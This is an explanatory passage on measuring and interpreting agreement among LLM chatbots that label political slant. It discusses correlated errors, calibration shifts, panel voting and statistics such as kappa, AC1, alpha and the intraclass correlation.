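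They tested the method on 18 British party manifestos and on 36 speeches by members of the European Parliament in ten languages. They also placed US senators by averaging the scores of 100 tweets each. The best models' results correlated above 0.90 with positions based on human coding or, for the senators, on voting records. For social policy in the manifestos, the sentence-by-sentence method worked better than submitting the whole document at once.

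Newer models do about as well. *JEV versus LLMs*, published in October 2026, repeats the tests on manifestos and speeches with the original prompts. It reports correlations of 0.947 to 0.977 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.905 to 0.974 for the smaller Qwen3.8-27B.

If a model's errors on single sentences are independent and have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over 100 sentences has a random error of about 2 points. The first few scores bring most of the benefit of averaging. In Le Mens and Gallego's data on tweets, one person's rating had a correlation of 0.55 with another's. Averaging two people's ratings raised the correlation to 0.63, averaging five raised it to 0.69, and averaging 14 raised it only to 0.72.

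Averaging more sentences does not remove a constant shift. If a model places every sentence 5 points too far left, the document's average is also 5 points too far left, however many sentences it has. Averaging over several models helps only to the extent that their shifts differ. Grok tends to spread scores and Gemini tends to squeeze them, so these errors would partly offset each other. If most of the models lean the same way, however, their average does too, and averaging cannot remove an error that all of them share.

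A simple average also gives the most influence to whichever model's ratings vary most. In the encyclopaedia study, DeepSeek gave nearly every article the same rating, so the average of the four judges would depend more on Claude than on DeepSeek, whether or not Claude is the better judge.

Corti and Siraj (2026), in *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the sentences of 41 manifestos from the 2024 European election on environmental and climate policy. An expert survey had also rated 25 of the parties, and the models' averaged scores put these in much the same order as the experts did. Even after averaging, though, the scores made the parties look systematically greener than the experts' ratings did. Corti and Siraj suggest that this gap may not be the models' mistake, because the models scored what parties promised, while the experts also knew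 what the parties had done. The prompts named each party, so the models may have used some of that knowledge too, despite an instruction not to.

Pooling models seems to improve the ordering most for texts that are hard to place. Robinson and colleagues pooled their models in three ways, and each combination's agreement with the human ranking was about 0.80, at least as high as any single model's. But on the pairs that both people and models found clear, the combinations' agreement fell to between 0.69 and 0.79, while several single models reached about 0.85.

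Averaging scores over sentences can miss the slant of a news article. One reason to answer "left" for the article about the rent cap was that it quotes a tenant and mentions the tenant's family but only paraphrases the landlords. No single sentence contains that imbalance. A model that scores the sentences separately could rate the tenant's words as left-leaning and the landlords' warning as right-leaning, giving an average near the centre. The method suits manifestos, which argue for one side throughout, better than news reports, whose slant may lie in what the writer selected or left out.

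### Correcting the scale itself

When the main problem is calibration, estimating each model's shift and stretch is a more direct remedy than averaging. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) had nine language models place political parties in the Middle East and North Africa. Gara points to two older survey-research techniques. Aldrich–McKelvey scaling uses items that many raters have scored to estimate how each rater distorts the common scale, then removes the distortion. With anchoring vignettes, every rater also scores the same short descriptions of invented cases. Differences between those scores show how each rater uses the scale, and researchers can adjust the other scores for these differences.

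Studies of other kinds of grading suggest that such corrections are often necessary and sometimes insufficient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audited 11 models that marked essays. On one set of essays, each model's marks had a correlation with human marks of between 0.47 and 0.56, but the models' average marks differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. The correlations don't show this difference, because adding the same number to every mark leaves a correlation unchanged. On some other sets, a model's severity varied with the quality of the essay, so no single adjustment could correct its marks.

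A correction for one model may also fail for its successor. *Rating the Raters* (2026), a study of how readily models flag content, found that models from the same provider could differ widely in severity. In political labelling, the two versions of Gemini that Buscemi and Proverbio tested leaned opposite ways, which may be an example of the same problem. Someone with a single article and two conflicting labels cannot make such a correction, because one pair of labels is not enough to tell a difference in calibration from an error.

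## The view that agreement between chatbots is weak evidence of correctness

Some researchers accept that chatbots often agree on a label but argue that this is weak evidence that the label is correct, because the chatbots may all have made the same mistake. Rescaling their scores would not reveal a shared mistake.

### Nine models and 12,000 articles

Kennedy and colleagues gave nine models the titles and text of 12,000 news articles, which AllSides had labelled left, centre or right in equal numbers. Every model received the same prompt, which included a few labelled examples. The table compares the models' answers with the AllSides labels.

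| Model | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.480 | 0.221 |
| GPT-5 | 0.475 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.470 | 0.205 |
| Grok 4 | 0.429 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.408 | 0.112 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.396 | 0.094 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.373 | 0.060 |
| Phi 4 mini | 0.354 | 0.031 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.335 | 0.003 |

With equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, kappa is accuracy on a different scale (1.5 × accuracy − 0.5). A model that answered "centre" every time would have an accuracy of 0.333 and a kappa of 0. Ministral scored only slightly higher than that, and even Claude matched AllSides on fewer than half the articles.

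Apart from DeepSeek, the commercial models agreed with each other much more, with pairwise kappas showing agreement "to a large extent". Llama and Qwen agreed less with those models and with each other, although their accuracy was not far below Grok's. Models can therefore have similar accuracy while getting different articles right.

Two chatbots can't both be correct on more articles than either one labels correctly. GPT-5 matched AllSides on 47.5 percent of the articles, so Claude and GPT-5 can't both have matched it on more than that. If they agreed with each other on 70 percent of the articles, for example, they would have chosen the same label but differed from AllSides on at least 22.5 percent, and these would be shared errors if the AllSides labels are right.

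### What independent errors would produce

Two models will sometimes choose the same wrong label by luck. To find out how often, suppose that each has accuracy p, that there are k labels to choose from, and that each model's wrong answers are spread evenly over the other labels. Suppose also that one model's errors have nothing to do with the other's. Both are right with probability p². Both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², and in that case they choose the same wrong label one time in k − 1. This gives:

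expected agreement = p² + (1 − p)² / (k − 1)

The next table applies the formula to three labels. Its last column gives the proportion of matching labels that are correct, which is p² divided by the expected agreement.

| Accuracy of each model | Expected agreement | Kappa between the models | Matching labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 63% |
| 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 92% |
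| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 99% |

If their errors were independent, two models as accurate as Claude would agree on 37 percent of the articles, only slightly more than the 33 percent expected from random guessing. Their kappa would be 0.05, which is too low to count as agreement to a large extent, so the commercial models' errors, measured against AllSides, were probably not independent.

People find agreement persuasive because it would be strong evidence if the models erred independently. If two models label articles left, center or right, each is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent and split evenly between the two wrong labels, then a label they both give is right 92 percent of the time. If they always give the same answer, a matching label is right only 70 percent of the time, so the second model adds no evidence.

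### The effect of a common centre default

The formula assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly across the other labels, but Kennedy and colleagues found that they are not. All the commercial models labelled articles "centre" much more often than AllSides did, and several of the other models did so to a lesser extent. Claude and GPT-5 used "left" and "right" more than most models, which helps explain why they did best. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training may push models towards cautious, centrist answers, but they did not test this.

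A common centre default makes models agree more often even if nothing about a particular article leads them both astray. Suppose two models both behave like this invented one, which also has an accuracy of 48 percent:

| AllSides label | Model answers "left" | Model answers "centre" | Model answers "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 32% | 63% | 5% |
| Centre | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Right | 5% | 63% | 32% |

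Suppose also that, among articles with the same AllSides label, the two models' answers are independent. They would then agree on 0.32² + 0.63² + 0.05², or 50 percent, of left articles, 50 percent of right articles and 66 percent of centre articles. Across all the articles, the centre default would therefore raise the expected agreement from 37 to 55 percent.

Kappa removes most of this increase because it corrects for how often each model uses each label. In the example, chance agreement is 52 percent and kappa is 0.07. Kennedy and colleagues used kappa to compare the models, so a shared tendency to default to the centre label is unlikely to explain the agreement they found on its own. The commercial models were probably also responding to the same features of particular articles.

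Comparing the models within each reference label can separate the two effects. In the example, each model is wrong on 68 percent of the articles that AllSides labels left. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.68², or 46 percent, of these articles. If both were instead wrong on 60 percent, the excess would show that they tend to fail on the same articles. How often they choose the same wrong label is less informative, because the centre default alone would make them do so 86 percent of the time when both are wrong. Kennedy and colleagues calculated one kappa per pair for the whole sample, so their figures do not separate the two effects.

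In the example, the value of a match also depends on the label. When one of these models answers "left", AllSides agrees 68 percent of the time, and when both models answer "left", the figure rises to 89 percent. For "centre", it rises only from 39 to 45 percent. If two chatbots had both called the article about the rent cap "left", the reader would have had much stronger reason to believe the label than if both had called it "centre". A match on "centre" would have been very weak evidence because the chatbots would give that answer to most articles.

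### Evidence from questions with known answers

Most research on shared errors uses questions whose answers are known, such as exam questions. It can show whether models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, but not how often chatbots mislabel the same news article.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right and three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choice. In a second set of 349 models, which answered questions that mostly had ten options, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

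Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, regardless of company. Kim and colleagues' statistical model of the first set estimates that when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they choose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time. If both are one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74 percent. The questions may explain part of this increase, since strong models fail mainly on hard questions, which may have one especially tempting wrong option. Still, the pattern gives little reason to expect newer, better chatbots to be more independent of each other.

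Kim and colleagues also tried a subjective task, which is closer to judging news. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the pairs themselves. For two average models from different companies, the gaps between their ratings and the human ones had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure probably overstates the shared error, because if the human rating of a résumé is too low, two accurate models will both appear to have rated it too high. Wrong AllSides labels could likewise make models seem to share errors.

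These patterns also make it risky to use one chatbot to check another. When Kim and colleagues graded models against a single stronger model's answers instead of the correct answers, the weaker models looked more accurate than they were, because they got credit for making the same mistakes as the stronger model.

Repeated runs of one model can also agree on a wrong answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Ding analysed answers to four-option, graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, answered each question 50 times and gave the same answer in at least 40 runs on 77 percent of them. Those answers were wrong 48 percent of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate, with 52 percent of its majority answers correct compared with 48 percent for GPT-4.1. A chatbot may likewise label an article "centre" in all 50 runs because of a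 fixed tendency rather than good evidence in the article.

Ding then compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the questions. The test allowed for each model's tendency to pick particular options, much as a comparison within each reference label allows for a tendency to default to centre. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, when these tendencies alone would have produced about 5 matches. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched on 10 of the 14 questions they both got wrong, again about twice the expected number. For Claude Opus 4.7 the figure was 6 of 12, which could more easily be luck. The samples are small, and Ding notes that a few of the questions may have the wrong official answer.

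### Accuracy matters as well as diversity

These results suggest choosing chatbots that are as different as possible. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may help less than expected. They looked at how often two models both accept the same false claim, which depends on each model's error rate (p₁ and p₂) and on the correlation r between their errors:

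shared error = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If two models each accept 20 percent of false claims and r is 0.3, they both accept 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16, or 8.8 percent. Halving the correlation would reduce this to 6.4 percent, while halving both error rates instead would reduce it to 3.7 percent. Choosing a more accurate second chatbot can therefore reduce shared errors more than choosing one whose errors are less correlated with the first's.

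Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on five sets of claims. In one analysis, they used the models' internal activity instead of their written answers to classify claims as true or false. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for two models from the same family, such as two versions of Llama, and 0.26 for models from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for models from different families, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent. With a different method of reading the internal activity, it was no lower.

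Some shared errors can be found without reference labels. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two was true. If two models each accept both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they share an error, which anyone can see without knowing which number is larger. A reader could adapt this by asking each chatbot, in separate conversations, whether an article leans left and whether it leans right. But the method misses consistent mistakes, such as calling every article about rent control left-leaning and never right-leaning.

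### How many votes a panel is worth

Someone with several chatbots might ask them all and take the most common label. If their errors are correlated, the panel has fewer independent opinions than members. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough equivalent number of independent votes for n models whose errors have an average correlation of r:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nine models count as nine independent votes if the correlation between them, r, is 0, and as one vote if r is 1. With r at 0.44, they count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two votes. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise the total above 1/r, which is about 2.3 here.

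The correlation of 0.44 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven developers chose the better of two chatbot responses. In the paper's main test, the same models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The reference answer was the most common choice among 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, equivalent to 2.2 votes. The panel's majority answer was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model.

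Like news labelling, this task has three labels with a neutral one in the middle, and people often disagree about the answer. The models also had something like a centre default, but the label they overused was "contradiction". Only 16.5 percent of the pairs had that reference answer, but wrongly choosing it accounted for about half of the mistakes on items that all nine models got wrong. This common default was not the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 1.9 to 2.4 votes when Kohli looked at each reference answer separately. Ambiguity didn't explain the result either, since the nine models were worth 2.7 votes on items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed.

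Choosing models from different companies hardly made their errors more independent. Each of the three pairs with the most closely correlated errors combined models from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation slightly. People's errors were more independent, and Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people would be worth four to six independent votes on tasks of this kind.

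All nine models gave the same answer to 319 items, and 9.1 percent of those answers were wrong. Independent models with the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on only about 0.02 percent of such items, so agreement was much weaker evidence of correctness than it would have been among independent models. It was still informative, because the majority was wrong 37 percent of the time when at least one model disagreed.

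A legal exam produced a similar result. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote provides no way to tell which model to follow.

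Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. But the majority label beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average accuracy was about 75 percent. A person who has several chatbots, without knowing which is best at judging news, would probably do better to take the majority label than to pick a chatbot at random.

The same exam shows that models can share an error because of a flaw in the question, so when all of them disagree with a reference label, there is good reason to check the label. All 15 models got the same five questions wrong. One of these depended on a document that the prompt did not include, another was ambiguous, and a third concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. Only one model correctly answered another question, in which an answer option read "thirty percent (10%)".

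### Why models might mislabel the same articles

Models from different companies learn from similar text, so they may pick up the same associations between words and political positions. Chatterjee's finding that tone affected models' labels more than experts' may be an example. If several models associate warm descriptions of Donald Trump with right-leaning articles, they may all mislabel a friendly centrist profile of him as right-leaning.

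Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, looked for such cues in models' ratings of news outlets. Six models read the homepages of 2,286 English-language outlets, rated each outlet as reliable or unreliable, assigned it a political orientation and listed the keywords behind the reliability rating. The models mostly agreed with NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites. The models tended to list terms such as "local news" for reliable outlets, and "trump", "biden" and "deep state" for unreliable ones.

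The six models also tended to make the same kind of mistake. Among outlets that NewsGuard considered reliable, they wrongly called right-leaning ones unreliable more often than centre or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suggest that this comes from the training text rather than from partisan preferences in the models. In their explanation, extremist language and misinformation often appear together in that text, so the models misjudge ordinary conservative journalism that shares some of the same vocabulary. If that is right, adding another model with similar training would not correct the error.

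The keywords are only indirect evidence, because a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its rating. They also concern reliability, not political orientation, and the models' orientation labels agreed well with NewsGuard's. The study therefore shows how shared associations could lead chatbots to make the same errors, but not that this happens when they judge whether an article leans left or right.

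Models may also share knowledge of an outlet's reputation. When Loru and colleagues gave models only an outlet's web address, Gemini's score for reliability ratings fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini's fell only from 0.79 to 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two chatbots that recognise a newspaper could therefore agree about an article without judging what it says.

### Whether the reference labels are to blame

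Another possible explanation for the low scores in the study by Kennedy and colleagues is that the models were often right and the AllSides labels were a poor guide to the text. In Dutta and colleagues' study of television, five models' ratings closely tracked those of trained human raters, so models can evidently detect partisanship when the material and the reference ratings suit the task.

The meaning of "centre" gives this explanation some support. Kennedy and colleagues took their articles from Baly and colleagues' collection, where "centre" means a centrist ideology, not a lack of bias. A model that labels articles "centre" when they have no obvious slant will use the label too often by that standard. The labels in that collection also nearly always match the outlet's label, so some may describe the newspaper better than the article.

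Kennedy and colleagues also asked the models to summarise articles with a deliberate slant and had Gemini 3 Pro label the results. Gemini labelled 95 percent of Grok's left-slanted summaries "left" and 83 percent of its right-slanted ones "right". When Grok summarised articles faithfully, Gemini's labels matched the AllSides label of the original only 44 percent of the time. Gemini could evidently recognise an obvious slant, so many of the original articles may not have had one. Kennedy and colleagues offer much the same explanation. However, Grok wrote these summaries and Gemini judged them, so the labels may reflect habits that the two models share.

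People can also overuse "centre" by this standard. For *The explanation makes sense*, two trained annotators labelled 60 short news items. The reference label for each item was its publisher's AllSides rating. Both annotators used "centre" more often than it appeared in the reference labels, and most of their disagreements with those labels were over whether a mild slant was enough to count.

The same annotators nevertheless matched the publishers' ratings on 90 and 82 percent of the items, far more often than any model matched AllSides in the larger study. The human and model results are not directly comparable, because the annotators belonged to the research team and the items were left, centre and right versions of the same 20 stories, which may have made the differences easier to see. But the annotators' high agreement with the ratings makes it hard to dismiss AllSides ratings as arbitrary.

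The AllSides labels would also have to be wrong very often for the models to be accurate. If a fifth of the labels were wrong and Claude had been right in every one of those cases, its accuracy would rise from 48 to 68 percent. That would be respectable for a three-way choice, but Claude would still have mislabeled almost a third of the articles.

The commercial models may agree because they made the same mistakes, or because they detected the same real features of the text that the AllSides labels do not capture. To find out which, researchers would need to have people read the articles on which the models agree with each other but not with AllSides, without telling the readers the outlet or either label.

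### What low agreement can rule out

The rate at which two models agree puts an upper limit on their average accuracy, even when the right labels are unknown. When the models disagree about an article, at most one of them can be right, so if they agree on a proportion A of the articles, their average accuracy can't be higher than (1 + A) / 2. For example, two models that agree on 60 percent of articles can't average more than 80 percent accuracy. High agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because two models could agree on every article and be wrong about all of them.

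This limit applies even without reference labels. In Chandra and colleagues' comparison of war reporting, DeepSeek and Gemini could have agreed on at most 57.8 percent of the *Guardian*'s articles about the Israel–Hamas war. If each article has one correct label, the two models' average accuracy on those articles was at most 79 percent.

Agreement is also what matters when replacing one model with another. A researcher who has labelled ten years of news with a model that is about to be retired needs a successor that gives the same labels. Otherwise a newspaper could appear to move left or right when the researcher changed models.

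## Which statistic shows whether chatbots agree

Part of the dispute over whether chatbots agree comes from the choice of statistic. Some statistics measure how often labels match, while others measure whether the models put articles in the same order. Two researchers can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same labels, and a low figure in one study can be consistent with a high figure in another.

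### When most articles are in the centre

Suppose models A and B label another 100 articles, this time from a news agency whose reports rarely lean either way.

| | B: left | B: centre | B: right | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: left** | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| **A: centre** | 5 | 78 | 5 | 88 |
| **A: right** | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| **Total for B** | 6 | 88 | 6 | 100 |

The models agree on 80 articles, so raw agreement is 0.80, as in the earlier balanced example, where kappa was 0.70. But chance agreement is now 0.06² + 0.88² + 0.06² ≈ 0.782, so kappa is only (0.80 − 0.782) / (1 − 0.782) ≈ 0.08.

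Kappa can be low even when two raters agree on most articles. *High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) discusses this prevalence problem and other puzzles about kappa. When one label is much more common than the others, two raters who ignored the articles would still agree most of the time, so raters who read them have little room to do better than chance.

Artstein and Poesio defend the low figure. They argue that reliable raters must be able to tell categories apart, and that when nearly everything falls into one category, the test is whether raters agree on the rare ones. Models A and B do badly on that test. Each labels 12 articles left or right, but only two articles are on both lists. A reader looking for the agency's partisan articles would get very different results from the two models.

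However, a low kappa does not prove that the models are poor judges. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) gives a formula for kappa when two raters sort cases into two categories and make independent errors. Suppose each rater correctly classifies 90 percent of the articles that lean and 90 percent of those that do not. They will agree on 82 percent of articles, regardless of how many lean. Their kappa is 0.64 if half the articles lean, but 0.25 if only one in 20 does.

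Kappas are therefore hard to compare between samples with different mixtures of articles. The mixture may help explain GPT-5's very low kappa in Banik and colleagues' sample, which consisted mostly of "Unbiased" and "Unclear" texts.

Raw agreement can mislead in the other direction. The four models in Vlahos and colleagues' study all gave the same rating to 33.7 percent of Wikipedia articles but only 14.2 percent of Grokipedia articles. Krippendorff's alpha was much closer, at 0.418 for Wikipedia and 0.375 for Grokipedia. Claude, the model least likely to call an article neutral, did so for 34.7 percent of Wikipedia articles and 15.2 percent of Grokipedia articles, close to the raw agreement figures. The models' ratings matched more often on Wikipedia, but they agreed only slightly better on which of its articles were biased.

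### What each coefficient treats as chance

Gwet's AC1 coefficient addresses the prevalence problem by using a different estimate of chance agreement in the kappa formula. Gwet argues that raters can agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that they probably guess on only some items. Guesses would tend to spread labels evenly across the categories, so a heavy concentration on one label suggests little guessing.

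Chance agreement for AC1 is the sum of p × (1 − p) over all the labels, divided by the number of labels minus one, where p is a label's average share across the models. For the news agency's articles, this is (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.88 × 0.12 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 2, or 0.109. AC1 is therefore 0.78, compared with a kappa of 0.08 for the same table.

Two older coefficients, S and Scott's pi, also use the kappa formula but define chance in other ways.

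| Coefficient | What "chance" means | Balanced example | Centre-heavy example |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Every label is equally likely | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Scott's pi | Both models pick labels at their combined average rates | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Cohen's kappa | Each model picks labels at its own rates | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Models guess on some articles, and less often when one label dominates | 0.70 | 0.78 |

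All four coefficients give the same result for the balanced example, so the choice matters mainly when the labels are uneven.

Gwet tested AC1 in a simulation where 95 percent of cases belonged to one category. Two raters each guessed on 5 percent of cases and classified the rest correctly. Kappa underestimated their true reliability by 32 to 39 percent, and AC1 by less than 1 percent.

The simulation assumes that raters are correct whenever they are not guessing. Chatbots that default to "centre" break this assumption, because they may give that answer consistently and still be wrong. If two models ignored the articles and picked labels at random, with "centre" 88 percent of the time and "left" and "right" 6 percent each, they would agree on about 78 percent of articles. Kappa would be about 0, but AC1 would be about 0.75. If both models always answered "centre", AC1 would be 1, its maximum,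 and kappa would be undefined because its formula would divide zero by zero.

An example that Gwet uses in favour of AC1 shows the same weakness. Two raters look for a trait in 125 people and agree about 118 of them, or 94 percent. One rater says that two people lack the trait, and the other says that five different people lack it. AC1 is 0.94 because the raters often agree on the common category, while kappa is −0.02 because they never agree on the rare one.

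A researcher who reports only one of these coefficients leaves out half of the result. The full table of labels is the best supplement, and agreement on each label is a useful summary of it. Agreement on a label is twice the number of articles that both models gave that label, divided by the total number of times the two models used it. For the news agency's articles, agreement is 156 / 176, or 0.89, on "centre" but only 2 / 12, or 0.17, on each of "left" and "right".

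Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa differ when models use the labels at different rates. Suppose two models, A and B, sort 100 articles into "left" and "not left" and agree on 60. If both label 50 articles left, pi and kappa are both 0.20. If A labels 70 left and B labels 30 left, pi is still 0.20, but kappa rises to 0.31. All 40 disagreements are then articles that only A labels left, as would happen if A had a lower threshold for "left" than B.

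Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, consider this a serious flaw in kappa, because systematic disagreement between raters raises it. Artstein and Poesio see a use for it. Suppose an optimistic analyst usually recommends buying shares and a pessimistic one usually recommends selling. They will seldom agree, but when they do, their advice deserves more confidence than the same advice from two like-minded analysts. Pi is therefore suited to judging whether models are interchangeable, and kappa to judging how much weight to give a match. Artstein and Poesio add that the two statistics usually differ little in practice.

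### Ordered labels, several models and missing answers

Jacob Cohen, who introduced kappa in 1960, published a weighted version in 1968 that can take account of the order of the labels:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / weighted disagreement expected by chance)

Weighted kappa gives each pair of labels a weight, which is 0 if they match. With quadratic weights, a disagreement of one step counts as 1 and a disagreement between "left" and "right" counts as 4. In the balanced example, the labels in all 20 disagreements were one step apart, so the observed disagreement is 0.20. The disagreement expected by chance, given how often each model used each label, is 1.28, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.20 / 1.28, or 0.84.

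Suppose the models had still agreed on 80 articles, but one had output "left" and the other "right" on each of the remaining 20. With about a third of the articles under each label, basic kappa would still be 0.70, but weighted kappa would fall to 0.39.

The result also depends on the weights. With linear weights, which count a two-step disagreement as twice a one-step disagreement, weighted kappa in the balanced example is 0.77 instead of 0.84. Researchers should therefore report which weights they used. In *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa and the C Ordinal*, Cicchetti and Fleiss recommend weighted kappa for ordered labels and find that it needs at least 20 to 100 cases, depending on the number of categories.

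For more than two models, one option is a coefficient that Joseph Fleiss proposed in 1971. It begins with the share of pairs of models that agree on each article. If m models label an article and n of them choose a particular label, then:

agreement on the article = sum of n × (n − 1) over all labels / (m × (m − 1))

If three of four chatbots say "centre" and one says "left", agreement is (3 × 2) / (4 × 3), or 0.5. A stricter measure requiring all four to match would count the article as a complete disagreement. Fleiss' kappa uses the average of these figures across articles in the same formula as Cohen's kappa. Chance agreement is the sum of the squared shares of each label, with all the models' answers combined. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa. It suits unordered labels when every model has labelled every article. A single figure for the group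 can obscure one unusual model, such as DeepSeek among the commercial models that Kennedy and colleagues tested, so reporting the figure for each pair is also useful.

Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it in terms of disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement is the average distance between labels that different raters gave the same item. The expected disagreement is the average distance between labels drawn from the whole set, regardless of item. The researcher chooses the distance to suit the data:

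- Nominal distance is 0 for a match and 1 for any mismatch. It suits labels with no order, and with two raters and many items it gives almost the same result as Scott's pi.
- Ordinal distance depends on how many of the labels in the data lie between two categories, counting half of those in the two categories themselves. Squaring that number gives the distance. It suits ordered labels when the steps may not be equal.
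- Interval distance is the squared difference between two numbers. It suits scores on which a difference of 10 points means the same everywhere.

The choice of distance can change alpha considerably. Hayes and Krippendorff give an example in which five people read 40 newspaper articles about an election and rated how each portrayed the challenger, from 0 for a sure loser to 3 for a likely winner. For the same ratings, alpha was 0.48 with nominal distance and 0.76 with ordinal distance. It was higher with ordinal distance because most of the disagreements were only one step apart, and ordinal distance counts these less than larger ones.

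Alpha also allows for missing answers, which are common when chatbots refuse a request or reply in the wrong format. In Krippendorff's example, four observers classify 12 items and 7 of the 48 possible answers are missing. An item with three answers still contributes three comparisons, but an item with only one drops out. Alpha for this example is 0.743 with nominal distance, 0.815 with ordinal and 0.849 with interval.

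If a chatbot refuses to label the most contentious articles, however, alpha measures its agreement with the other chatbots only on the easier articles that remain, so the refusal rate needs to be reported too.

### Scores, correlation and a constant shift

Numerical scores show in more detail how models differ. In the next example, model B scores every article 4 points higher than model A. Scores below −2 count as left, scores from −2 to 2 as centre, and scores above 2 as right.

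| Article | A's score | B's score | A's label | B's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −2 | Left | Centre |
| 2 | −3 | 1 | Left | Centre |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | Centre | Right |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | Right | Right |
| 5 | 6 | 10 | Right | Right |

Only two of the five labels match, and kappa is 0.12. Someone who saw just the labels would conclude that the models hardly agree.

Pearson's correlation gives the opposite impression. It measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

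r = covariance of the two models' scores / (standard deviation of A × standard deviation of B)

The value here is 1, the maximum, because neither a constant shift nor a stretch affects it. Spearman's correlation, which applies the same formula to the articles' ranks, is also 1. Spearman's is better when only the order matters, because it stays at 1 even if one model bunches its scores at one end of the scale. It is less informative when a model gives most articles the same score, as ChatGPT-4 did in Buscemi and Proverbio's test, because those articles all tie.

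Interval alpha falls between these results. The scores for each article differ by 4 points, so the observed disagreement is 4², or 16. The average squared difference between any two of the ten scores is 48.9. Alpha is therefore 1 − 16 / 48.9, or 0.67.

The intraclass correlation is another common measure of agreement between scores. It divides the variation in scores into differences between articles, differences between the models' averages, and everything else. Patrick Shrout and Joseph Fleiss described its main versions in 1979. Two of them treat a constant shift differently:

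absolute agreement = article variance / (article variance + model variance + remaining variance)

consistency = article variance / (article variance + remaining variance)

In the example, the article variance is 22.5, the model variance is 8 and the residual variance is 0. Absolute agreement is therefore 22.5 / 30.5, or 0.74, and consistency is 1. Absolute agreement suits someone who wants to use one model's scores in place of another's, while consistency suits someone who only wants to compare articles scored by the same model.

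Some versions of the intraclass correlation describe the reliability of a single rater, and others describe the reliability of several raters' average. Wessel and colleagues report both kinds of reliability for people who rated bias in news articles from 1 to 6. Interval alpha, which describes a single rater, was 0.39, and an intraclass correlation for averaged ratings was 0.54. These results are consistent, because if one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.39, the average of two people's ratings should have a reliability of about (2 × 0.39) / (1 + 0.39), or 0.56. Reporting the reliability of the average can therefore make agreement look better, which is misleading for a reader who will consult only one chatbot.

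Like Pearson's correlation, alpha and the intraclass correlation tend to fall when the articles are politically similar, even if the models' scores are no further apart, so it helps to give the difference between scores in scale points. Wessel and colleagues also report that two people's ratings of the same article differed by 1.36 points on average, and that 63 percent of pairs of ratings were within one point.

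### Splitting disagreement into its parts

Comparing Pearson's correlation with interval alpha can suggest that models differ in calibration. If the scores are on a numerical scale, a researcher can go further and calculate how much of the disagreement comes from shift, stretch and article-specific differences:

mean squared difference = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)² + 2 × (1 − r) × (product of the standard deviations)

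The standard deviations in this formula divide by the number of articles rather than by that number minus one. The first term measures the shift between the models, and the second measures the stretch. The third measures disagreement about particular articles, which should be small if chatbots order texts alike.

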